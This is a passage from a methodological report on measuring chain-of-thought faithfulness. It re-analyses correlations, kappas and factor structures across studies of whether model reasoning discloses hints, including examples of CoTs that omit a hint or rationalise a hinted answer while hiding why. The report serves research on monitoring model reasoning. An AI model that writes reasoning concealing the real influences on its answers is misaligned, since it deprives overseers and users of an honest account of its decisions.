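The model that can solve 20% of the questions gets half of its correct answers by guessing, and only a quarter of those are correct again after rewording. The model that can solve 80% therefore appears much more robust, although neither model is sensitive to wording.

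In this example, consistency equals correctness. They differ only when a model has firm false beliefs, which make it consistent but wrong. The formulas allow a model to repeat the same mistake three times, so the observed correlation of 0.928 is an empirical finding. It suggests either that the models rarely did this or that something in the procedure affected both scores.

### Holding correctness constant

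Robustness and efficiency correlate at 0.566. With correctness held constant, their partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.566 - 0.627 \times 0.917}{\sqrt{(1-0.627^2)(1-0.917^2)}} = \frac{-0.009}{0.311} = -0.029.$$

Correctness accounts for the entire correlation. Şenol and colleagues report similar falls in correlation for two other pairs. The last three rows of this table are this report's calculations from their matrix.

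| Pair | Correlation | With correctness held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and efficiency | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Consistency and efficiency | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Consistency and robustness | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Efficiency and stability | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Consistency and stability | 0.46 | −0.24 |
| Robustness and stability | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Only robustness and stability stay clearly related. This is the best evidence in the matrix that robustness is a property separate from accuracy, because the two scores come from different material. The robustness score uses answers to reworded questions, while the stability score uses the text of repeated CoTs. Noise in the correctness score probably explains little of the relationship, since each observation is based on more than 200 questions.

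Still, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.44 correlation is wide, about 0.07 to 0.70, even if the 28 observations are treated as independent. The two smallest models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, may also account for much of the correlation. In the first version of the study, removing them lowered the correlation between robustness and stability from 0.72 to 0.47.

Whether the adjustment removes an artifact depends on why correctness and the other score are correlated. If both depend on how many answers a model knows, as in the guessing example, a raw robustness score misrepresents the model's sensitivity to wording, and adjusting for correctness is right. But if a model checks each step of its reasoning against the question, the checking might make it both more accurate and harder to mislead with a new wording. Adjusting for correctness would then remove part of the robustness the researcher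 wanted to measure.

An experiment could tell the two cases apart by raising accuracy without changing how the model reasons, for example by adding the facts it lacks to the prompt. If robustness rises by as much as the gain in accuracy predicts, missing knowledge was probably the cause.

A correlation of 0.928 means only that, for models like these, measuring consistency adds little to what correctness already predicts. Consistency can still matter in practice, because someone who asks a model the same question twice wants the same answer, whatever the reason for it.

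### A correction that changed the rankings

The first version of the study reported a correlation of 0.160 between correctness and consistency, rather than 0.928. That version measured consistency by comparing the full text of responses, so two responses that gave the same answer in different words could count as a disagreement. Şenol and colleagues then changed the procedure to measure consistency, like correctness, using a final answer extracted from each response and put into a standard form.

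The original StrategyQA figures look suspicious because five of the seven models scored between 0.333 and 0.336 on consistency, far below the 0.50 that coin flips would average. The lowest possible score is 0.333, because with three yes-or-no answers, at least one of the three pairs must agree.

After the correction, 9 of the 15 pairs of scores had correlations above 0.50, compared with 4 before. The model rankings also varied much less across the seven sets of weights that RQEval uses to combine the six scores for different uses. In the first version, DeepSeek-V3 ranked second and GPT-4o-mini fourth when accuracy had the most weight. Under the weights for legal work, which favour coherence and consistency, DeepSeek-V3 fell to fifth and GPT-4o-mini rose to second. The study presented such reversals as a main reason to measure several dimensions.

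In the corrected version, six of the seven sets of weights produce the same ranking, with Claude Haiku 4.5 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and GPT-4o-mini fifth. The ranking differs only with the weights for small devices, which give half the total weight to efficiency. With those weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash overtakes DeepSeek-V3 by 0.662 to 0.657, and Phi-2 overtakes Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.460 to 0.459. Şenol and colleagues warn against reading much into gaps this small. They also fixed errors in two of the sets of weights, so the new extraction procedure may not account for every change from the earlier version.

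In the first version, consistency met the usual test of discriminant validity, and so looked like a distinct property, because it measured wording as well as answers. The correction may have introduced the opposite problem, making distinct properties look related, since four of the scores now depend on whether the software can find an answer in the response. GPT-4o-mini's corrected consistency on StrategyQA is 0.531, barely better than coin flips. If some responses hit the 256-token limit before reaching an answer, a model that finishes quickly would look more correct, consistent, robust and efficient. The common cause of these scores would then partly be a tendency to write short, tidy answers.

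### How many components?

Principal-component analysis replaces a set of scores with components, which are weighted sums of those scores. Each component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. A component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures, in units of one score's variance. With six scores, the eigenvalues add up to 6, and a component with an eigenvalue of 3 captures as much variance as three of the scores.

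Şenol and colleagues did not run this analysis. As an illustration, applying it to their corrected matrix gives a first eigenvalue of 3.76 (63% of the variance), a second of 1.13 (19%) and a third of about 0.6. This table shows each score's correlation with the two largest components.

| Score | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Consistency | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Efficiency | 0.91 | 0.26 |
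| Robustness | 0.80 | −0.23 |
| Stability | 0.73 | −0.34 |
| Local coherence | −0.18 | 0.90 |

Component 1 looks like accuracy, and component 2 is mostly local coherence. Component 2's eigenvalue of 1.13 is no evidence that coherence is a meaningful property, because any score unrelated to the rest, even a column of random numbers, produces an eigenvalue of about 1 by itself. Under the common rule of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the six scores would still be taken to reflect two properties.

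A stricter rule, parallel analysis, compares each eigenvalue with the corresponding one from random data of the same size. By this report's estimate, six unrelated scores with 28 observations would have a second eigenvalue of about 1.3. Only component 1 meets this stricter rule.

Neither count is reliable. Each model appears four times in the 28 observations, and each question set seven times, so they contain much less information than 28 independent observations would. The observations also mix differences between models with differences between question sets. For example, random guesses agree half the time on yes-or-no questions but almost never on open-ended arithmetic, so Şenol and colleagues advise against comparing consistency across sets. Finally, one coherence score can't establish a common factor, because that requires several measures that agree. A better study would have dozens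 of unrelated models and at least three measures of each property, including faithfulness and usefulness.

### One factor or eight?

Larger analyses exist for ordinary benchmarks, which score answers rather than reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the results of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

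A factor this strong could easily affect measures of reasoning. If general ability accounted for 75% of the variance in both a faithfulness score and a robustness score, and raised both, the two would correlate at 0.75 even if they had nothing else in common. None of the 10 benchmarks measured CoT scores, so it is an open question whether ability influences them nearly that much.

The number of factors also depends on which tasks are chosen and on the rule for counting factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and exact adherence to facts and numbers. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed to cover 85% of the variance, a rule that tends to retain more factors than parallel analysis. They don't claim that eight is the only correct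 number.

They also explain that they preferred factor analysis to principal components because principal components capture all the variance in the scores, including variance specific to one task, whereas factor analysis models only the variance that tasks share. In the RQEval matrix, local coherence dominates a component of its own because it shares so little variance with the other scores.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2025 Oxford thesis, warns that a general factor may largely reflect model size rather than an ability. In 19 reasoning tasks, the thesis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together. Models' scores on that factor rose with the logarithm of their parameter count, which predicted 47% of the variance in those scores. Removing the part of each task score predicted by size lowered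 the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

So size explains some of the agreement, but not most of it. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because models of equal size can have very different amounts of training. Because the thesis treats size as a cause of ability, removing everything that size predicts would also remove much of the ability.

The single dominant factor also depended on how the scores were scaled. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, with slow gains near the bottom and top of the scale. In the thesis, transforming the scores to straighten this curve produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the jointly explained variance. Accounting for model size afterwards changed these shares very little. The number of factors can therefore depend as much on the units of the scores as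 on any theory about what lies behind them. Faithfulness scores that measure how often answers change also have a floor and a ceiling, so they could be affected in the same way.

### Unfaithfulness as disguised accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) made the best-known claim that a faithfulness score really measures accuracy, in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They examined a measure from Lanham and colleagues, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a CoT. A high share counts as unfaithful, on the grounds that the model didn't need its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had used this measure to compare models of different sizes because it predicted the results of their mistake and early-answering tests well.

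In those comparisons, unfaithfulness first fell as models grew and then rose again. Bentham and colleagues found a similar pattern in some of the three older model families they tested, on the same eight sets of multiple-choice questions. But they suspected that the weakest models gave the same answer twice only because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked the question again without a CoT, and recorded how often the model chose the same letter as before. They then divided:

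$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of same answers with and without CoT}}{\text{share of same letters after shuffling}}.$$

Before the correction, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in unfaithfulness across combinations of model and question set. After the correction, it explained 74%, and more accurate models appeared less faithful. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure was too simple to capture faithfulness.

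The size of that change deserves some suspicion, because the correction itself brings accuracy into the score. These are three invented models answering questions with four options, where the right answer is equally likely to be under any letter:

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with and without CoT | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
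| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |

When the answer options are reordered, an accurate model chooses the right answer under its new letter, so it has a small denominator and a high normalised score. The original measure rates the model that always chooses A and the model that is always right as equally unfaithful, but the normalised measure gives the accurate one a higher score. Some of the 74% may therefore come from the division and not from the faithfulness measure Bentham and colleagues set out to test.

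The original measure still depends on accuracy. The 2.5% figure describes only a linear relationship, so it would miss one in which weak models score high because they repeat a letter and strong models because they repeat the right answer. High accuracy also limits how often a model's answers can change. If a model is right 90% of the time both with and without a CoT, its answers can differ on at most 20% of the questions. Such a model must look mostly unfaithful on this measure, however well its CoTs describe its reasoning.

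The result is best read as a warning about measures that compare answers with and without a CoT. It doesn't apply to tests of whether a CoT discloses a hint, for example, because a model doesn't score higher on those by getting questions wrong.

### Correctness and faithfulness in single answers

Later work examined whether the link with accuracy also holds for individual CoTs. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 CoTs from four models as faithful or unfaithful, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used the labels mainly to test automatic detectors, but found different counts in the data Shen and colleagues released.

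| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published counts, correct answers | 605 | 185 | 77% |
| Published counts, wrong answers | 189 | 204 | 48% |
| Released data, correct answers | 682 | 107 | 86% |
| Released data, wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 55% |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. For the published counts, this report calculates it as

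$$\phi = \frac{605 \times 204 - 185 \times 189}{\sqrt{790 \times 393 \times 794 \times 389}} = 0.29,$$

where the denominator uses the totals for correct, wrong, faithful and unfaithful CoTs. The released data give 0.35. On either version, knowing whether an answer is right explains only 8% to 13% of the variance in the faithfulness label. About half of the wrong answers came with a CoT that the experts judged faithful.

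Splitting a continuous property into two categories makes its correlation with other properties look smaller. If correctness and faithfulness both reflect continuous, normally distributed properties, the underlying correlations would be about 0.45 and 0.56. These are moderate, but still far below what one would expect if faithfulness and accuracy were the same property.

The way experts labelled the CoTs could also exaggerate the link. They looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps, contradictions and selective explanations. Many of these are also signs of bad reasoning, which tends to lead to wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues add that the experts plausibly knew which answers were correct when they judged the CoTs.

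Until July 2026, the documentation for the released data swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers. Anyone who relied on it would have calculated a coefficient with the wrong sign, −0.35, and concluded that wrong answers came with more faithful reasoning.

Shen and colleagues also argue that accuracy and faithfulness diverge across models. On the algebra questions, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful CoTs (26.0% against 22.0%). With roughly 75 CoTs from each model, the four-point difference in unfaithfulness could easily be chance.

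The direction of the association is more informative, because it differs between measures. In the experts' labels, correct answers more often go with faithful CoTs, while on the normalised measure of Bentham and colleagues, more accurate models look less faithful. Both results can hold, because the first compares single answers and the second compares models. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy inflates every score. If accuracy raises some faithfulness scores and lowers others, it will make measures of faithfulness disagree, and two scores that look unrelated might agree better once researchers control for accuracy.

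## Do different measures of faithfulness agree?

If faithfulness is one property, its measures should agree even when their methods differ. The easiest test of this changes only the classifier that judges the CoT. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. Each classifier judged whether the CoT acknowledged the hint.

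### Three classifiers, one set of cases

Young (2026) collected the cases for *Lie to Me* by giving 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with public weights. The comparison covers five kinds of hint: a professor's suggestion (sycophancy), a claim that the model gave a certain answer earlier (consistency), an answer in the question's metadata, an answer in grading code (grader), and an answer from improperly obtained information (unethical).

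The classifiers gave different rates of acknowledgement:

- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline ran the same search, then let three language models vote on the cases the search had missed. Its rate was 82.6%.
- A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Its rate was 69.7%.

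The pipeline accepts everything the search accepts, so the two are bound to agree on many cases. Comparing the pipeline with the judge is a better test of agreement. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline's rate was 94.8% and the judge's was 74.8%. The often-quoted figure of 39% for that model came from a different prompt, model version and judge.

The choice of classifier also changes which hints models seem to hide. With the pipeline, sycophancy hints had the highest acknowledgment rate, at 97.3%. With the judge, their rate was 53.9%, lower than for any other kind except consistency hints. Young had predicted that metadata and grader hints would have the lowest rates. The judge's results don't match that prediction, but metadata hints did have the lowest rate with the pipeline.

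### What a kappa of 0.06 means

Two classifiers that both accept most CoTs will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated. For sycophancy hints, Young reports a kappa of 0.06, from these counts:

| | Judge: acknowledged | Judge: not acknowledged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
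| Pipeline: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The observed agreement is

$$p_o = \frac{1{,}095 + 54}{2{,}034} = 0.5649,$$

and the agreement expected by chance is

$$p_e = \frac{1{,}978}{2{,}034}\times\frac{1{,}097}{2{,}034} + \frac{56}{2{,}034}\times\frac{937}{2{,}034} = 0.5372.$$

Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.0277}{0.4628} = 0.06.$$

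This looks like almost no agreement. But the pipeline accepted 1,978 CoTs and the judge only 1,097, so they had to disagree on at least 881. They disagreed on 885, just four more than the minimum. With the same totals and the fewest possible disagreements, kappa would be

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{(1{,}097 + 56)/2{,}034 - 0.5372}{0.4628} = 0.064.$$

The classifiers agreed nearly as often as possible given how many CoTs each accepted. The judge accepted almost none of the CoTs that the pipeline rejected, but it rejected many that the pipeline accepted.

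Two thresholds on one scale would behave this way. The scale might run from never mentioning the professor, to a passing mention, to giving the professor's opinion as a reason. The pipeline's threshold would be any mention, and the judge's would be giving the opinion as a reason. In a typical disagreement described by Young, the pipeline accepts a response that the judge does not, in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B.

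Young interprets the gap differently, as "not measurement error; it is construct divergence". On this view, the pipeline measures whether a CoT mentions the hint, and the judge measures dependence on the hint. The counts can't rule this out. A CoT can hardly give the professor's opinion as a reason without mentioning the professor, so the pipeline would also accept the CoTs that the judge accepts, even if dependence were a separate property. The evidence also comes mainly from the 56 CoTs that the pipeline rejected. A better check would have the judge rate each CoT from 1 to 10. If lowering the cutoff reproduced the pipeline's verdicts, a difference in strictness would explain the disagreement.

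### Errors in both directions

For other hints, each classifier accepted many CoTs that the other rejected. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Young's counts. The odds ratio is the odds that the judge accepts a CoT when the pipeline accepts it, divided by the odds when the pipeline rejects it. It equals 1 if the verdicts are unrelated. If the two classifiers accept different numbers of CoTs, this limits how high kappa can be, but not the odds ratio.

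| Hint | Only pipeline accepts | Only judge accepts | Kappa | Highest possible kappa | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 883 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 33 |
| Consistency | 267 | 52 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Metadata | 151 | 297 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 5.3 |
| Grader | 313 | 230 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 8.7 |
| Unethical | 432 | 141 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 9.4 |

Sycophancy has the lowest kappa but the highest odds ratio. That odds ratio, 33, is imprecise (95% interval about 8 to 138) because one of the four counts behind it is only 2. Even so, these counts give no evidence that the classifiers were worse at agreeing about sycophancy hints than about the other hints.

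The results for consistency hints are the hardest to explain as a difference in strictness. The judge accepted 40% of the CoTs that the pipeline accepted and 25% of those it rejected, so one verdict is a weak predictor of the other. If the two classifiers applied different thresholds to the same scale, the stricter one would never accept a CoT that the more lenient one rejected, so this pattern could only arise with a lot of error.

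Such errors might arise with metadata hints. Young gives the example of a CoT in which the model writes that an answer is the most consistent with the expected format. The keyword search finds no match, but the judge treats "expected format" as a reference to the metadata, though it might just be a stock phrase. The pipeline's three language models could also miss an acknowledgement that comes late in the model's thinking, because they read at most 4,000 characters of it.

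Young also reports a significant difference between the two classifiers for every kind of hint, using McNemar's test. The test compares how often the classifiers disagree in each direction, so it mainly detects whether one is stricter than the other. If the disagreements split evenly, it would find no significant difference, however many there were. Its statistic is 877 for sycophancy but only 12.7 for grader hints, although the classifiers disagreed on 543 grader cases.

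### Why the model rankings changed

The pipeline's and the judge's rankings of the 12 models correlated at 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first according to the pipeline and seventh according to the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth and third, respectively.

Some of this reshuffling could happen even if all models acknowledged each kind of hint at the same rate. A model's overall rate covers only the cases in which a hint swayed it, and models differ in which hints sway them. Suppose two hypothetical models both acknowledge sycophancy hints and grader hints at the average rates in Young's data. Sycophancy hints make up 80% of Model A's cases and 20% of Model B's, and grader hints make up the rest.

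| | Pipeline | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 59% |
| Model B | 84% | 73% |

Model A gets a higher faithfulness score from the pipeline and a lower one from the judge, even though the models behave the same way. Comparing the models separately for each kind of hint would remove this effect.

A difference in strictness cannot explain OLMo-3.1-32B's result. The judge, supposedly the stricter classifier, accepted 81.0% of the model's CoTs, while the pipeline accepted 71.9%, so the judge accepted at least 90 CoTs that the pipeline rejected. To find out whether this model conceals hints, a developer would have to read some of those CoTs.

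### Tests compared across models

Young's classifiers are all designed to detect acknowledgement of a hint. Parcalabescu and Frank compared a much more varied set of tests, eight existing ones and one of their own, on 11 models and five tasks with 100 questions per task. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-2, are now largely outdated, but few studies have compared so many tests.

Pass rates varied widely between tests. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 7B passed the hint test on 1% of questions, early answering on 53% and the mistake test on 58%. One test may simply be harder than another, so different pass rates do not mean that the tests disagree about which models are more faithful. Correlations across models are more informative. Those below are calculated from the published pass rates and leave out GPT-2, which almost never changed its answer and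 so scored about 0% on three tests and 100% on the hint test.

| Task | Early answering and mistakes | Early answering and filler | Hints and mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Whom does a pronoun refer to? | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Which statement defies common sense? | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Did one event cause another? | 0.96 | 0.88 | −0.49 |
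| Logical deduction | 0.86 | 0.92 | −0.27 |

Tests that edit the CoT and count changed answers mostly agree with one another but not with the hint test. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only ten models (the interval for the 0.13 correlation runs from −0.55 to 0.70). Still, the same pattern appears on all five tasks, except that early answering and filler correlate at only 0.19 on the pronoun task.

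The scores group by method, which could result from a general tendency to change answers. A model that changes its answers easily gets higher scores on all the editing tests but tends to get a lower score on the hint test, because Parcalabescu and Frank count a CoT as passing whenever the hint fails to change the answer. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the editing tests measure faithfulness, and the low ones are weak evidence that disclosing a hint is a separate property. Scoring acknowledgement only when the hint changes the answer, as Young does, would remove the most obvious reason for the scores to move in opposite directions.

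Parcalabescu and Frank also checked whether the measures agree on individual questions. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, masks parts of the input to estimate how much each part contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Scores range from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that the answer and the explanation rely on the parts of the input in the same proportions. Unlike the older tests, CC-SHAP needs no edits and gives a graded score for each question.

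CC-SHAP barely correlates with the mistake test. Over 40 combinations of model and task, again excluding GPT-2 and the causal task, the correlations average 0.01 and range from −0.31 to 0.29. With 100 questions in each combination, unrelated scores would produce nearly as much scatter. Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP agrees most often with the counterfactual test, but they count any correlation of at least 0.10 as agreement, a level that two unrelated scores would reach about one time in six. Over the same four tasks, CC-SHAP's average correlation with the counterfactual test is 0.07.

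### CoTs that omit the hint but pass other tests

Zaman and Srivastava approached the question from the other side. They collected CoTs that had failed the hint test and gave them the filler and unlearning tests as well. This table pools their counts over three kinds of hint and all the question sets they used:

| Model | Passed the filler test | Passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24% of 4,570 | 26% of 3,155 |
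| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% of 745 | 76% of 400 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% of 273 | 77% of 122 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% of 890 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 26% of 587 | Not tested |

A CoT can omit a hint and still affect the answer. These results support Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion that the hint test alone can't establish that a CoT is unfaithful. But the results vary a lot around the averages. Gemma failed both tests on all 83 of its StrategyQA questions with a professor's hint, while Qwen passed the filler test on 47 of 65 OpenBookQA questions where black squares marked the hinted option.

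Zaman and Srivastava ran the extra tests only on CoTs that had failed the hint test by omitting the hint, so the table can't show how well the tests agree. Llama 3.2 3B passed the filler test on 41% of these CoTs. If it also passed on 41% of the CoTs that acknowledged the hint, the two tests would be unrelated. If it passed on 90% of them, the tests would agree fairly well despite many exceptions.

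The filler and unlearning tests are also hard to compare. The unlearning test requires the model to give the same answer with and without its CoT, while a CoT passes the filler test when removing it changes the answer. The unlearning test therefore can't be applied to most CoTs that pass the filler test. On one set of science questions with black-square hints, 95 of Llama 3.2 3B's CoTs omitted the hint. Of these, 58 passed the filler test and 37 did not, and the unlearning test could be applied to 34. Almost no CoTs could be used to measure a correlation between the two tests' results.

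A further experiment measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the CoT. Zaman and Srivastava took a CoT that the model had written after seeing the hint, attached it to the question without the hint, and recorded the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{hinted answer} \mid x, c_h) - p(\text{hinted answer} \mid x, c),$$

where $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ the CoT written without it, and $c_h$ the CoT written with it. For professor hints, the average effect was reliably different from zero in all three smaller models, even though the CoTs did not acknowledge the hint. Qwen3 32B was an exception for metadata hints, where the effect was negative.

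This result shows that these CoTs influenced the models' answers, but it isn't very reassuring. In one example, a model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstacles, which made the hinted answer look right. Such a CoT helps to produce the answer and hides why the model was looking for that answer. Someone studying whether models use their written steps would count it as a success, while a safety team looking for undisclosed influences would count it as a failure.

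### More attempts, more acknowledgements

Zaman and Srivastava also tested their view that many of these CoTs are merely incomplete. If they are right, a model that writes many CoTs for the same question should mention the hint in some of them. They sampled 128 CoTs per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would acknowledge the hint. If $n$ of the samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those acknowledge it, the estimate is

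$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For professor hints, Gemma's average was close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. The other two small models improved less and stayed below 0.5. For metadata and black-square hints, extra samples helped Qwen3 32B but made little difference to the small models.

A rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula guarantees that the score rises with more attempts. If 2 of 32 samples acknowledge the hint, the score is 0.06 for one attempt and 0.76 for sixteen. Random acknowledgements would therefore produce a steady rise, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a rise doesn't fit the idea that a model is faithful only occasionally and at random. The difference between hints is more useful, because it suggests that some models can readily mention a professor but almost never mention metadata, however many attempts are sampled.

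How people use the CoT also matters. When only some CoTs mention the professor, a researcher who samples sixteen is more likely to see the mention than a doctor who sees only one.

### Agreement inside the model

One might expect measures that look at a model's internal activations to agree better, since they don't depend on how an edit is worded. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compares four such measures. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper treats each feature as a concept and compares the concepts active when the model answers directly with those active when it answers after a CoT.

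Three of the measures describe how much the two sets of concepts overlap. The fourth, $\Delta p$, is causal. It measures how far the probability of the direct answer falls when the shared concepts are removed from that answer. If $p$ drops from 0.90 to 0.30, $\Delta p$ is 0.60, which suggests that the answer depended on concepts that were also active after the CoT.

Across five models and four question sets, overlap and $\Delta p$ were only weakly correlated, and in early layers the correlation was sometimes negative. When overlap was above its median, $\Delta p$ was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08 when each measure is classed as high or low. Both measures use the same model, activations and autoencoder, which should have made them more likely to agree.

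Noise in $\Delta p$ is probably not the main reason. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with a wider or a sparser autoencoder, and the new $\Delta p$ values correlated above 0.8 with the original ones. These methods are very similar, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard their agreement is a partial check of reliability. $\Delta p$ also depends on the layer. For Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA, it averaged 0.145 over the layers but reached 0.350 in one of them, so two researchers using the same measure could reach different conclusions if they picked different layers.

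The relationship is weak because two answers can share many concepts that have little effect on either of them, just as two essays on elephants will both mention trunks whether or not trunks matter to the argument. Overlap is different from causal importance, so the low correlation is a good reason not to use overlap as an easier substitute for $\Delta p$. It doesn't show whether $\Delta p$ itself measures the faithfulness of the written text. The same work also found shared concepts that mattered to the answer but did not appear in the CoT.

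### Three scores from one edit

By contrast, Resck and colleagues report that their faithfulness scores "agree well". They recorded whether the answer changed, how much the original answer's probability fell, and how much the logarithm of that probability fell. Each pair of scores had an ordinary correlation of at least 0.67 for every kind of edit.

All three scores come from the same edited CoT and the same model response, and differ only in the final formula. If an edit accidentally damages the text, or changes a word that has nothing to do with the answer, the error affects all three scores. Agreement between them therefore doesn't show that the result would hold for other edits. It also doesn't establish convergent validity, which requires different methods.

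The rank correlations look less impressive. For the mistake test, the fall in probability and the change of answer have a rank correlation of only 0.48. As with kappa, this is about as high as it could be. If a share $p$ of answers change, and every changed answer has a larger fall in probability than every unchanged one, the rank correlation is

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

Mistakes changed 8% of the answers, which gives a ceiling of 0.47, and paraphrases changed 16%, which gives a ceiling of 0.63. The observed values, 0.48 and 0.64, are slightly higher, which rounding and ties can explain. The two scores disagree only because one of them puts more than 80% of the chains of thought into a single category.

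The same study also compared four different edits, and agreement among these is stronger evidence than agreement among the three formulas. With all four edits, models' reliance on their CoTs increased more on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions as languages became scarcer online, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. For reasoning questions alone, early answering suggested that models relied less on their CoTs in the scarcer languages, but the other edits showed much weaker trends. Different tests can therefore support the same broad conclusion without being interchangeable.

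### Unreliable, invalid or distinct?

The disagreements between measures of faithfulness could come from noisy scores, invalid measures or distinct facets of faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank provide some evidence about noise, having repeated the tests three times for seven models on the common-sense task. The older tests had large standard deviations because the models wrote different explanations each time, while CC-SHAP's scores hardly changed. These results don't give a reliability coefficient, which also depends on how much the models differ. CC-SHAP's averages for the ten larger models on that task ranged only from −0.09 to 0.14, so small errors could change the models' ranking. Young applied each classifier once and had no human labels, so the comparison can't separate random errors from lasting differences in how they classify.

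Noise seems insufficient to explain why hint scores and mistake scores barely correlate across models. On the same common-sense task, the ten models' hint scores ranged from 4% to 75% and their mistake scores from 9% to 43%. With 100 questions per model, random error would account for about 3% of the variance in the hint scores and 17% in the mistake scores. Two tests of the same property with this much noise should correlate at about 0.90. The observed correlation was 0.01, and the top of its interval was 0.63. The cause could just be that a readiness to change answers affects the two scores in opposite directions.

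Noise could matter far more for individual questions. When Gemma wrote one CoT per question, the judge found an acknowledgement in about 18% of the cases where a professor's hint had worked. If every attempt at every question had an independent 18% chance of an acknowledgement, sixteen attempts would yield at least one for 96% of questions. If Gemma instead always acknowledged the hint on some questions and never on others, the figure would still be 18%. The reported figure for sixteen attempts is nearly 90%, much closer to what independent chances would produce. The comparison is rough because the 18% comes from a different sampling setting, but it suggests that one CoT is a poor guide to how Gemma handles a given question. A second test that used a fresh CoT could easily disagree with the first for this reason alone.

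Zaman and Srivastava also found direct evidence of invalid verdicts when they labelled 100 cases by hand and compared the labels with their language-model judge's verdicts. The judge was right in 80% of cases, but a judge that always answered "no" would have been right in 84%, because people found an acknowledgement in only 16. The judge found 5 of those 16 and had 9 false positives, for a kappa of about 0.22. GPT-4o found 4 and had only 1 false positive. Zaman and Srivastava's main result survives these errors, because the overall pattern held when they repeated their filler and unlearning tests on CoTs that did not contain even the words of the hint. But the errors make it risky to treat a judge's verdict on a single CoT as the truth.

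The case for distinct facets rests mainly on CoTs for which two tests give different verdicts that both seem right, and less on the low correlations. The CoT about the electrical path influenced the answer but left out the hint. More reliable tests would still give different verdicts on it, because one measures whether the answer depends on the text and the other measures whether the text discloses outside influences. Better reliability might, however, resolve the disagreement over the consistency hints in Young's data, where two classifiers meant to detect acknowledgement barely agreed. It would be premature to divide acknowledgement into two properties until someone has checked those classifiers against people's judgements.

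A study could separate these explanations by running every test twice on the same CoTs, including CoTs that acknowledge the hint, and reporting how many each test excluded. It would also need human labels for a sample, and would report the observed agreement alongside the highest agreement that the totals allow. Another check is to train a model to raise one score and see whether the others rise too.

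## What happens when a model is trained on one measure

Experiments can help when correlations are ambiguous. If two tests measure the same property, training that increases that property should raise both scores.

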